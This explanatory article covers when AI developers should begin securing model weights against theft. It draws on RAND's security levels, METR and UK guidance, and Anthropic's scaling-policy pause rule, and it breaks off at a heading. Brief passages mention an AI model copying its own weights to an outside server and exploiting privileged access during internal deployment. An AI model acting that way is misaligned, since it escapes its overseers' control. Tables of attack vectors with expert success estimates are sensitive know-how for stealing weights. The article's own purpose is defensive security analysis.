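# Requiring security for AI model weights during training rather than at release

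## Model weights, training stages and the moments when a security rule can begin

A training-time security rule requires an AI developer to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, against theft while the model is still being trained. The alternative is a rule that starts at release, when the developer offers the model to outside users. Developers began writing training-time rules into their own policies in 2023, and legislators later took up the idea in draft and enacted laws. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew its rule on pausing training, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused training over its Astra model. Much of the dispute is about when protection should begin, because starting early costs money and slows research, but the weights may be stolen if developers wait.

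### What weights are and why a copy is enough

A language model consists of a design, called its architecture, and a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Training starts with more or less random weights and gradually adjusts them until the model predicts text well. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

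A thief doesn't need a perfect copy, either. Models still work decently when each weight is rounded to four bits, so a thief can take a much smaller file. Many large models also consist of specialised sub-networks and use only some of them for any given word. RAND warned that even a quarter of such a model's weights might carry dangerous abilities.

Someone who steals a weight file can also train the model further. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, pointed out that a thief can remove the developer's safety training. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, compared this with the theft of a training method. A thief can run and retrain a stolen model with no further research, but still needs chips, data and engineers to get anything out of a stolen method.

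None of this can be undone, because nobody can recall a copied file. The closest evidence comes from models whose developers published the weights on purpose. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that these developers can neither withdraw access nor monitor use. The same is true of a stolen copy, though a thief may prefer to keep it private. RAND counted one, perhaps two, irreversible leaks of leading models that had already happened, based on press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. After a theft, a company can only train a better model and wait for the stolen one to become obsolete.

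### A model's life, and who can reach the weights

**Planning.** Before any weights exist, the developer is already making decisions that determine how well it can protect them later. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strictest level of protection, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and chips with built-in protections. A developer cannot influence a chip's design once it is finished. The draft also requires each isolated set of machines that holds the weights to be in a single building, which may rule out training one model across distant sites.

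**Pretraining** is the first and usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. The weights exist from the first step, spread across the chips of the training cluster. At intervals the developer saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, so that training can resume after a hardware failure. Each checkpoint is a working but unfinished model that a thief could continue training. The training software, the storage systems and the engineers who run them all have access to the weights. AI agents now work at this stage too. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company's researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug that model's training run. An agent can do this job without reading the weights, but the job puts it close to the machines that hold them.

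**Post-training** turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent through further training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for good answers. More people work on the model at this stage to fine-tune it, test it and study its internal workings, and they make more copies of the weights. RAND noted that researchers may copy weights to a separate server to work on them, so a company network can hold several untracked copies. Thiergart said in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' laptops.

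The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should be allowed to access the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. A developer can resolve part of this disagreement by letting researchers use the weights without being able to read or copy them. Researchers send inputs and training signals through a restricted interface and get results back.

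**Internal deployment** begins when the developer's own staff and systems start to use the model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) stresses that this can be a temporary phase before release or a permanent arrangement. Most staff use the model through an interface, much as a customer would, while the weights stay on the servers behind it. The model itself may have more access than the staff do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists a model exploiting privileged access to weights and training systems among the possible risks of this stage. It calls for developers to disclose roughly how many employees can use such models and how senior they are.

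Internal deployment can begin before training finishes. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's statement that it put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 into internal use during late-stage training. The time between internal use and release varies. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before release, and according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI kept its o1 model secret for ten months. Redwood thinks such gaps are usually shorter now because competition pushes companies to release quickly. The more recent case of Claude Mythos Preview fits that view. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, staff first got an early version on 24 February. That six-week gap is still long enough for someone to copy the weights.

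**Release.** Most leading developers sell access to their models over the internet. Customers send and receive text, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. Sometimes a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines, and the developer then depends on that organisation to keep the weights secure. A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download, after which there is no point in guarding the remaining copies.

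### Three meanings of "security"

Rules on weight security deal with theft, the copying of weights by outsiders or disloyal insiders. Discussions of AI security mix up this problem with two others, misuse and containment. Preventing misuse means stopping people with ordinary access from getting the model to help with, say, a cyberattack. Containment means keeping the model from acting outside the environment in which its developer has placed it.

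Theft of model weights and misuse of a model through legitimate access need different remedies. A filter that refuses dangerous requests does not stop a thief, who can run the stolen model without the filter, and even perfect security for the weights does not stop a paying customer from asking for something harmful. RAND's study dealt only with the weights, though it called protection against the misuse of legitimate access important too. Some incidents are hard to classify. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. This was a security failure, but the group reportedly gained use of the model, which Anthropic could cut off, rather than a copy of the weights, which it could not have cut off.

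Preventing theft overlaps with containing the model, because a model could copy its own weights to an outside server. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a distinct form of insider threat and say that defences against hostile states would cover much of it. For example, a physical limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights works the same way whether a spy or the model is sending it. Their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at a misbehaving model.

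### RAND's five security levels

Whether model weights are secure depends on the attacker. Developers and policymakers now widely use RAND's scale, which defines five levels of protection by the most capable attacker each should stop. The right-hand column gives RAND's rough measure of the attack, as reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

| Level | Attacker that it is meant to stop | Rough scale of the attack |
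|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with few resources but real access |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus the resources of a state |
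| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure built over decades |

The levels are cumulative, and RAND's benchmark rises from two independent layers of defence at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The definitions also become weaker towards the top. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system is one for which a developer could plausibly claim this.

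Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, with some well below. *Closing the AI Security Gap* later put them at roughly SL3. If the later estimate is right, they can expect to stop a criminal gang but not a determined intelligence service.

### Five moments at which a duty can start

Suppose a developer plans a model called Heron. Training starts on 1 March and runs at a steady rate for 90 days, using 3 × 10^26 operations in total. Every four weeks the developer tests the latest checkpoint for dangerous abilities. The test on 26 April shows nothing alarming. The test on 24 May shows that Heron could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. In this example, that reaches the capability threshold, which is the level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which stronger protection becomes compulsory. Post-training ends on 15 July,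 and staff start using the finished model that day. The developer releases Heron on 1 November.

Suppose also that five possible rules all demand SL3 protection, and differ only in when the duty starts.

| The duty starts | Date for Heron | Days since the first weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run begins | 1 March | 0 |
| At a compute threshold of 10^26 operations | 31 March | 30 |
| At a capability threshold, found by testing | 24 May | 84 |
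| When the finished model is stored or used internally | 15 July | 136 |
| At release | 1 November | 245 |

The day counts overstate the differences somewhat, because Heron's earliest checkpoints are hardly worth stealing. How each date compares with 24 May matters more.

A rule that starts **before the run** requires the developer to have SL3 working on 1 March, which probably means building it during the previous year. Nobody can test the model before it exists, so the rule has to rely on a forecast based on the size of the run and the abilities of earlier models. If the forecast overestimates the danger, the developer pays to guard a harmless model.

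A **compute threshold** is easier to administer. The developer can count operations, so it knows in February that Heron will cross the threshold on 31 March. In this case, protection begins nearly eight weeks before the alarming test. But compute is only a proxy for capability. A rival with better training methods might build an equally dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations and never trigger the rule. Anthropic tries to correct this weakness with a measure of "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms.

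A **capability threshold** ties the duty to the danger itself, but the developer cannot predict when the duty will begin. Heron may have crossed the threshold at any time after 26 April, so up to four weeks of dangerous checkpoints may already be stored under weaker protection. If SL3 is not ready on 24 May, the developer must pause the run until it is, or continue in breach of the rule. A safety buffer, which starts the duty at some margin below the threshold, makes a forced pause less likely.

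Rules that start at any of these three moments are training-time triggers: they bind the developer whatever its plans for release.

A duty that starts with the **finished model** is only a partial solution, because by 15 July a dangerous Heron has existed for at least 52 days. People could also dispute what "finished" means, particularly if staff were already using snapshots in June. Real laws have similar weaknesses. Pistillo regards it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment at all, partly because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service.

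Under a **release trigger**, the duty starts 161 days after the alarming test. The developer could comply in full and still have lost the weights in June. If it kept Heron for its own research, the duty would never start. That is a realistic possibility for the most capable systems. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view in the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models that can carry out AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release.

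## The case for protecting weights before release, as made in 2023 and 2024

The argument for protecting a model's weights during training is that someone can steal them as soon as they exist. The safeguards that developers add for release, such as filters and account bans, do not restrict a thief who runs a copy elsewhere, and nobody can undo the theft. Strong security also takes longer to build than a model takes to train. A developer that starts building it after finding a dangerous ability will therefore have a dangerous model under weak protection for some time, and one that waits until release will leave it weakly protected for even longer.

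The points about copying, filters and irreversibility are facts about the technology. The claim about building time is an engineering estimate, and a fairly safe one for the higher security levels. The rest of the argument is a judgment that some attacker can get past the developer's existing defences, wants the model before the public has seen it, and could do more harm with it than with models anyone can already download. RAND (2024) accepted this last condition, saying that the right level of security depends partly on whether people can get comparable abilities by other means.

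### METR and the UK government on timing

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) links security to the period when a model is being built. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It proposed that each developer publish a policy stating which abilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop deploying or improving models until its protections were strong enough.

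METR's main example was a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its developer would have to ensure that users, including its own staff, could not get that help from the model, and that security was strong enough to stop any malicious actor from stealing the weights. The controls on users have to work before deployment, but strong security is, in METR's words, "needed before it is safe to build the model".

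The proposal is weaker on what happens if a developer misses that deadline. A developer that cannot control users can keep the model away from them, but it still has weights that need securing. METR said the developer should protect those weights as well as it can and avoid developing further models with such abilities until its security is good enough. That delays the next model but leaves the current one under whatever protection the developer has.

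METR also allowed an exception for competition. A developer might continue in some circumstances if it thought its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which came out the same month, made the general idea a company rule about when Anthropic could train or continue training a model.

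Similar advice appeared a month later in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of practices that officials published five days before the country's AI Safety Summit. They stressed that they were not requiring any of it. The menu follows a model's life more closely than METR's proposal does:

- Before training, the developer tests earlier or smaller models to forecast what the new one will be able to do, and assesses the risk of building it at all, because someone might steal it.
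- During training, it tests the model at checkpoints chosen in advance, and prepares to pause the run if the model reaches a risk threshold before the agreed protections are ready.
- It sets some thresholds deliberately low, as safety buffers.
- At a given threshold, it may need to have its security in place before even its own staff use the model.

The UK government also separated models that are dangerous to possess from models that are dangerous only if many people can use them. The case for early security applies only to the first kind. A model that could flood the internet with spam, for instance, may need no special protection until release.

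METR restated the point about timing most clearly in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It argued that a developer can end misuse by customers by taking a model offline, and can end the risks of internal use by no longer using the model internally, but if it stops training, it still has weights that someone can steal. By this test, training is harder to reverse than release, at least for a company that sells access and keeps the weights to itself.

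METR criticised testing models just before release, as if they were cars or toys. That approach makes sense when the main danger is to the customer. METR thought a better comparison for AI models that could help build biological weapons or automate AI research was laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which need strong security long before anyone uses their results. It recommended that developers secure their existing weights before developing more powerful models.

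### How RAND estimated the threat

Whether this matters in practice depends on how easily someone could steal the weights. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed attempt to find out in *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND study that defined the five security levels. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six information security specialists in national security agencies. The others were prominent figures in the security industry, independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers, and specialists in insider threats.

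The researchers used interviews and published sources to compile 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. These range from guessing passwords to military takeover. The researchers generally required evidence that someone had used a vector successfully in the real world. They also included some vectors on expert testimony, either because several experts knew of real cases that were not public or because most of those who commented thought a new technique was likely to work. Much of the evidence comes from attacks on other targets, such as the spyware that attackers put on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company.

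The experts then estimated how likely each vector was to succeed for each of five types of attacker. A selection follows.

| Step towards the weights | Amateur | Lone professional | Crime syndicate or insider | State, standard operation | State, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick an employee | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Find and use an unknown software flaw | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
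| Find a less secure copy of sensitive data | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribe someone or win their cooperation | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Get an agent hired | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Reach a network with no outside connection | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

Each figure is the chance that one operation completes one useful step, and stealing a model may take several steps. The estimates assume the target is an average technology company with only basic security, roughly SL1, plus whatever specific defence the attack is meant to overcome. They are also loose, since most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The researchers describe the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not an average.

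The row on less secure copies is the most relevant to training, because researchers make extra copies of the weights while they are still working on a model. If one copy is on a poorly protected server, the main store's defences hardly matter. A developer could fix this with ordinary technology.

The experts' estimates were fairly close together for criminals and insiders but diverged for states. RAND found that the experts also disagreed about defences. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The public record cannot settle this, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. The case for early protection against criminals and insiders is therefore reasonably well supported, but extending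 it to the most capable states depends much more on which experts one believes.

### RAND's advice on starting early

Nevo and colleagues listed eight urgent measures, most of which a developer could complete in about a year if it prioritized them. The measures include moving all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hiring outside teams to try to steal the weights as a real attacker would. Leading developers had not fully carried them out in 2024.

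Defences against the most capable states, such as a completely isolated network for training and research, might take far longer, perhaps five years. The researchers doubted that companies would build these defences unprompted, and advised starting soon. RAND added that a developer in a hurry may have to start the slowest measures for the higher security levels before it finishes the lower ones.

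This supports the premise about building time. Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, trains for 90 days. If a developer started even the one-year list on the first day of training, it would finish about nine months after pretraining ended.

RAND's security levels cover models in training, which it counted among the five environments where developers must protect models, alongside research, internal deployment and two kinds of release. But RAND did not say when a level should apply, and did not tie any level to a date, an amount of computation or a test result. It stated that the levels do not imply what security anyone requires, and that its lists of measures are not a compliance regime.

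RAND came closest to a timing rule when it remarked, in discussing its scope, that developers might in future apply the measures according to each model's assessed risk, or by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. A large model halfway through training often falls into the second group, but RAND mentioned this possibility only in passing. The rule that weights should be secured during training comes from METR and, in softer form, from the UK government. Anyone who cites RAND for the claim that a model needs SL3 or SL4 during training is combining RAND's security levels with that rule.

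### What a delay does to the chance of theft

To illustrate how much the timing matters, suppose Heron crosses its capability threshold five months before release, and thieves have a 2% chance of stealing the weights each month under existing security. The chance that they succeed at least once in *n* months is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If the chance of theft is 2% a month and a release trigger means the developer doesn't improve its security for five months, the chance of theft before better protection starts is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. With a training-time trigger that takes effect after one month, the chance is 2%.

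That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the training-time trigger, because thieves can still succeed in the remaining four months despite the better security. If the extra security lowers the monthly chance of theft to *q*, the total chance over the *n* months before release is 1 − 0.98 × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹. The table shows the result for different intervals, assuming one month to act in each case.

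| Months from threshold to release | Release trigger | Training-time trigger, monthly chance falls to 1% | Training-time trigger, monthly chance falls to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.5% | 3.7% |

If a model is released one month after it is finished, the early trigger has no benefit, because the protection arrives on release day. With a two-month gap, it prevents at most about two percentage points of risk. The benefit is large when the gap is long and the new security is much better than the old. If developers now release models within weeks of finishing them, the choice of trigger matters less for those models and much more for any they keep for internal use.

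The result also depends on allowing the developer one month to act. If the developer needs three months, the chance of theft before the weights are protected rises to 5.9%. If it needs five months or longer, the training-time trigger is no better than the release trigger. RAND estimated that the urgent measures would take about a year. A rule requiring developers to protect the weights once a test result is alarming therefore does very little unless they have done most of the work beforehand.

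Pausing the run stops Heron from becoming more dangerous, but the existing checkpoints still face a 2% monthly chance of theft unless the developer also takes them offline. If the better security were already working when Heron crossed the threshold, the monthly chance would be 0.2%, and the chance of theft over the five months would be only 1%. This is the best argument for a safety buffer, or for a duty that starts before the run.

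The 2% monthly chance is invented. RAND's scores cannot supply a real figure because they do not measure how many operations a developer faces in a month. The chance is also unlikely to stay constant. METR conceded that keeping a model secret gives it some protection, since fewer people know there is anything to steal. If secrecy halved the monthly chance before release, the release trigger's 9.6% would fall to 4.9%.

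The formula also understates the case for early protection because it treats each month as a fresh attempt, whereas real intruders stay in the network. RAND noted that most advanced hacking groups, such as those working for states, persist for years before anyone discovers them. An intruder who entered Heron's network in April may still be there when the new defences take effect in June, and may already know a way around them.

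### Is an unfinished model worth stealing?

One objection is that a thief gains little from an early checkpoint. This is a good argument against requiring high security from the first step of every large run, since guarding the weights slows researchers down.

The objection weakens as training goes on. Someone who steals the weights near the end of pretraining gets most of what the developer paid for and lacks mainly the post-training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe many post-training methods as relatively cheap and straightforward, and warn that small teams or even individuals could use them to strengthen models that are already public. The same methods should work on a stolen model.

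An intruder can also break into a developer's systems early in training and wait to copy the weights until they are valuable. Defences against intruders therefore have to be working some time before that point, even if nobody would bother to steal the first checkpoints. A rule based on a capability threshold already exempts the early weeks of training, when the weights are worthless, but its weakness is that the developer has to notice when the model reaches the threshold.

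### Secrets other than weights

An objection that is harder to answer is that a developer's training methods may leak before its weights do. A rival that learned those methods might build its own model, and securing the original weights would then have achieved little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took up this problem in a 2026 RAND study of "algorithmic insights", their term for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include model designs, ways of selecting data, post-training methods, and tricks for running a finished model more efficiently.

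They consulted 20 experts in AI research and security, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and found the insights much harder to protect than weights. This is because a developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, while an insight may fit into a few sentences and exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Workshop participants said even some of the field's most important ideas could have leaked through a casual conversation at a party.

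The researchers identified 44 attack vectors. Six were new, including drawing insights out of people in conversation, recruiting former employees and reading over someone's shoulder. The experts rated several vectors, including exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, as feasible even for amateurs because they depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They worried most about people, including employees who reveal information by accident.

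Insights can also be more valuable than weights, because a single stolen model becomes outdated, while a better training method improves every model the thief goes on to build. According to figures cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, the same performance takes an eighth of the computation after two years. Even a developer that never loses its weights therefore only delays others from building a similar model.

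How much this weakens the case for weight security depends on the attacker. A terrorist group or criminal gang lacks the chips, data and engineers to use a stolen training method, so the weights are the right thing to guard from them. They might still sell the method to someone better equipped. A state with its own chips and researchers may do nearly as well by learning the methods from a few conversations with the right people. Spending heavily to protect the weights from such a state while leaving the methods exposed would be a questionable use of money.

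The researchers still saw value in weight security. Their security levels for insights assume that the developer has already protected the weights, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. They thought a developer might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights but only the second level for its insights, if it believed the weights were more likely to be targeted. The higher levels of insight security would probably disrupt daily work more than the same levels of weight security, because they restrict what a developer's researchers may discuss and even where they may travel.

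The objection is a reason to start protection earlier. A training method exists before the run that uses it, often in the notes of people who tried it on smaller models. A duty that starts when Heron's tests give alarming results on 24 May would come too late to protect the methods that produced Heron, and so would one that starts with the first weights on 1 March.

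## Anthropic's rule for pausing training, 2023 to 2025

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training whenever a model was about to become too dangerous for the company's security measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, calls this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The promise remained, in changing forms, until February 2026, when Anthropic dropped what Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* calls its core pledge.

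### Separate rules for having a model and for using it

Version 1.0 sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its Claude 2 model at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to help an attacker much. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

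The policy set containment measures and deployment measures for each level. Containment measures provided security against the dangers of merely having the model, above all theft, and Anthropic had to have them working before it trained an ASL-3 model. Deployment measures, such as filters and other controls on users, addressed the dangers of using the model and could wait until customers or staff were about to use it.

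At ASL-3, containment meant that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to get the weights, and that states could not get them without significant expense. Anthropic promised to share training methods and settings only with staff who needed them, which partly addresses the problem of leaked methods. It also promised to define ASL-4, the next level up, before training any ASL-3 model.

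Under Anthropic's rule, ASL-3 applied if the model was dangerous at any stage of training, for instance after pretraining but before it had learned to refuse anything. It also applied if someone could bring out the dangerous ability with further work costing less than 1% of the original training, which would be up to $780,000 at GPT-4's reported training cost. These conditions prevented a developer from escaping the rule by arguing that its model refused dangerous requests or wasn't finished.

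### A test at every fourfold rise in effective compute

Anthropic timed its tests by effective compute, which it defined as roughly the computation a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. For example, if a new method gets the same result with half the operations, a run of 10^26 operations counts as 2 × 10^26. Anthropic planned to infer this number from the model's performance, such as how well it predicts text it has not seen before, because it cannot be measured directly on the chips.

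The policy required tests for the next level's abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run. It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and in the tools around the model.

A model can change a great deal over the fourfold rise in effective compute between tests, so Anthropic designed the tests to give early warning and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. If a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of *T*, the tests should give a warning from *T*/6 onwards. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just below *T*/6 and finds nothing. The next test comes at 4 × *T*/6, or two-thirds of *T*, before the model becomes dangerous. If a run progressing at a steady rate reaches that point on day 40, staff have until day 60 to finish testing and act. Without the buffer, a test just below *T* would find nothing and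 the next would come at 4*T*, long after the model became dangerous.

The calculation is valid only if testers know how far below *T* their tests respond. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it could not yet predict such a margin with confidence.

If a test did raise the alarm, version 1.0 set out what Anthropic would do:

- If it already had the containment measures for the next level, it would switch them on before continuing to train.
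- If it did not have them, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write better tests and update the policy before resuming.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed into the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights at once. Senior staff, including the chief executive, would then decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

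METR had asked only that a developer in this last position protect the weights as well as it could, so Anthropic's rule was stricter. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading recklessly for an imminent global catastrophe, Anthropic might loosen the rules substantially after consulting governments. Ordinary competition did not justify an exception. When Anthropic judged how much danger its model added, it would not count other companies' dangerous models as part of the existing risk, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom".

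### Version 2.2 as a procedure

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024 and amended it in March and May 2025. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic (2026) lists no later version until February 2026.

In the later versions, "ASL" refers to a set of safeguards and no longer to a type of model. A model requires the ASL-3 Security Standard if it reaches either of two capability thresholds. It reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic set out the following steps for checking whether a model has reached either threshold.

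1. **Preliminary assessment.** Staff compare the model with the last one that went through full testing. The new model needs full testing if its effective compute is at least four times higher, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation have accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, can also order full testing at any time. Otherwise the model needs no more tests.
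2. **Comprehensive assessment.** Staff try to show that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold, even after improvements that a moderately resourced group could make. They work out how people might misuse the model, test a version without safety training, and use the tools and expertise that a realistic attacker would have. They also forecast how the results will change before the next round. All this should ideally take about a month.
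3. **Decision.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence is good enough. If it is not, Anthropic acts as though the model has passed the threshold.
4. **Upgrade.** Anthropic applies the ASL-3 safeguards and checks in parallel that the model does not need ASL-4.

The two triggers for full testing should come at a similar pace. Anthropic estimated that the computation behind leading models grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year up to 2024, and that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8. Combined, that is growth of nearly twelve times a year, so a fourfold rise takes just under seven months. A single large training run can cover several fourfold rises much faster.

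The decision step puts the burden of proof on the developer. Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, would need ASL-3 as soon as its test results stopped being reassuring, even if nobody had proved that it could help build a weapon. Anthropic recognised that this might happen long before a model was demonstrably close to a threshold. The rule therefore serves some of the same purpose as the old sixfold buffer, but it depends much more on the judgment of two executives. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold rise until the ASL-3 measures were ready.

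Most of the other changes since 2023 loosened the policy.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | At every fourfold rise in effective compute, explicitly including the middle of a run, and every three months | At a fourfold rise, or after six months of accumulated improvements |
| Margin for error | Sixfold buffer | No fixed buffer, but a threshold counts as passed if Anthropic cannot rule it out |
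| Planning ahead | Anthropic defines ASL-4 before it trains an ASL-3 model | Anthropic reconsiders its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards |
| Protection against states | States cannot steal the weights without significant expense | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic are out of scope |
| Rivals | Exception only for an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection and so creates a serious risk for the world |

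Anthropic had reasons for some of these changes. It found that testing every three months rushed staff, who did better work with more time. To use the new exception for rivals, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Even so, the exception is much closer to the one METR had allowed for competition, and a company in a close race could invoke it fairly easily.

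### If ASL-3 security is not ready

Section 6.2 of version 2.2 covers models that need ASL-3 safeguards Anthropic cannot apply immediately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve interim measures that are quicker to set up but give the same level of assurance. For security, Anthropic gave the example of moving the weights to an isolated, single-purpose network that meets the ASL-3 standard. That would keep the weights safe but make the model very hard to work on. The two executives must share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

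If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights. The company expected this to happen rarely, if ever. Deletion removes the risk of later theft only if staff find every copy.

These measures protect an existing model. Section 6.2 also restricts the training of new ones: "We will not train models with comparable or greater capabilities". Anthropic monitors a new model during pretraining and compares it with the model that needs ASL-3 security. If the new model's capabilities become comparable, Anthropic pauses training until it has implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard and established that the standard is enough for the new model. Anthropic introduced this clause in version 2.0.

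Footnote 13 in version 2.2 defines "comparable or greater" as an effective compute at least equal to the earlier model's. It also allows training to resume once the security standard is in place, even if Anthropic has not met the deployment standard. This follows from the 2023 distinction between having a model and using it. Filters on customers' requests have no effect until the model has customers, and a developer can build them while the model trains. However, Anthropic's deployment standards also cover its own employees, so permission to resume training does not let staff use the model freely.

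The clause is less clear about the first model to reach a threshold. Suppose Heron's developer followed version 2.2 and, on 24 May, in the middle of the run, could not rule out that Heron had reached a threshold. Further training would make Heron more capable than the checkpoint that failed the test, so on a literal reading the developer would have to pause. But the clause compares two models and seems to have been written for a successor. The policy left such ambiguities to the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive.

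### A worked example of the pause

Suppose a finished model, Heron, needs ASL-3 security, which its developer does not yet have. Heron took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The developer now starts training a successor, Osprey, with ten times Heron's effective compute. If the training methods are the same, Osprey will take 3 × 10^27 operations and will match Heron a tenth of the way through. If the run takes 100 days at a steady rate, the developer must pause on about day 10.

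A run planned at *K* times the effective compute of the earlier model reaches that model's level after about 1/*K* of its computation. Osprey would pause halfway through if it were planned at twice Heron's effective compute. A model planned to stay below Heron's effective compute would never have to pause, however poor the security.

The date is approximate. If the developer's methods have become twice as efficient since Heron, the same 3 × 10^27 operations amount to twenty times Heron's effective compute, and Osprey matches Heron on day 5.

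Other factors delay parity. Osprey will probably be a larger network, which needs more operations for each word of training text. If it is three times Heron's size, then on day 10 it has trained on only a third as much text as Heron did, and is probably the worse model. Developers also tend to make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, which improves performance. Only Heron has had that benefit by day 10.

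The pause date is also uncertain because effective compute is hard to measure. By version 2.0, Anthropic planned to track it with a weighted mix of tasks in areas such as coding and science, and called this an open research question. If Osprey caught up in coding on day 9 and in biology on day 14, the pause date would depend on the weight given to each subject. Effective compute also compares models as they come out of pretraining. In an ordinary test on day 10, Osprey might do much worse than the finished Heron only because it has had no post-training, which a thief could add.

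The developer therefore can't just put the pause in the calendar. It has to start watching Osprey closely within days.

### ASL-3 arrives with Claude Opus 4

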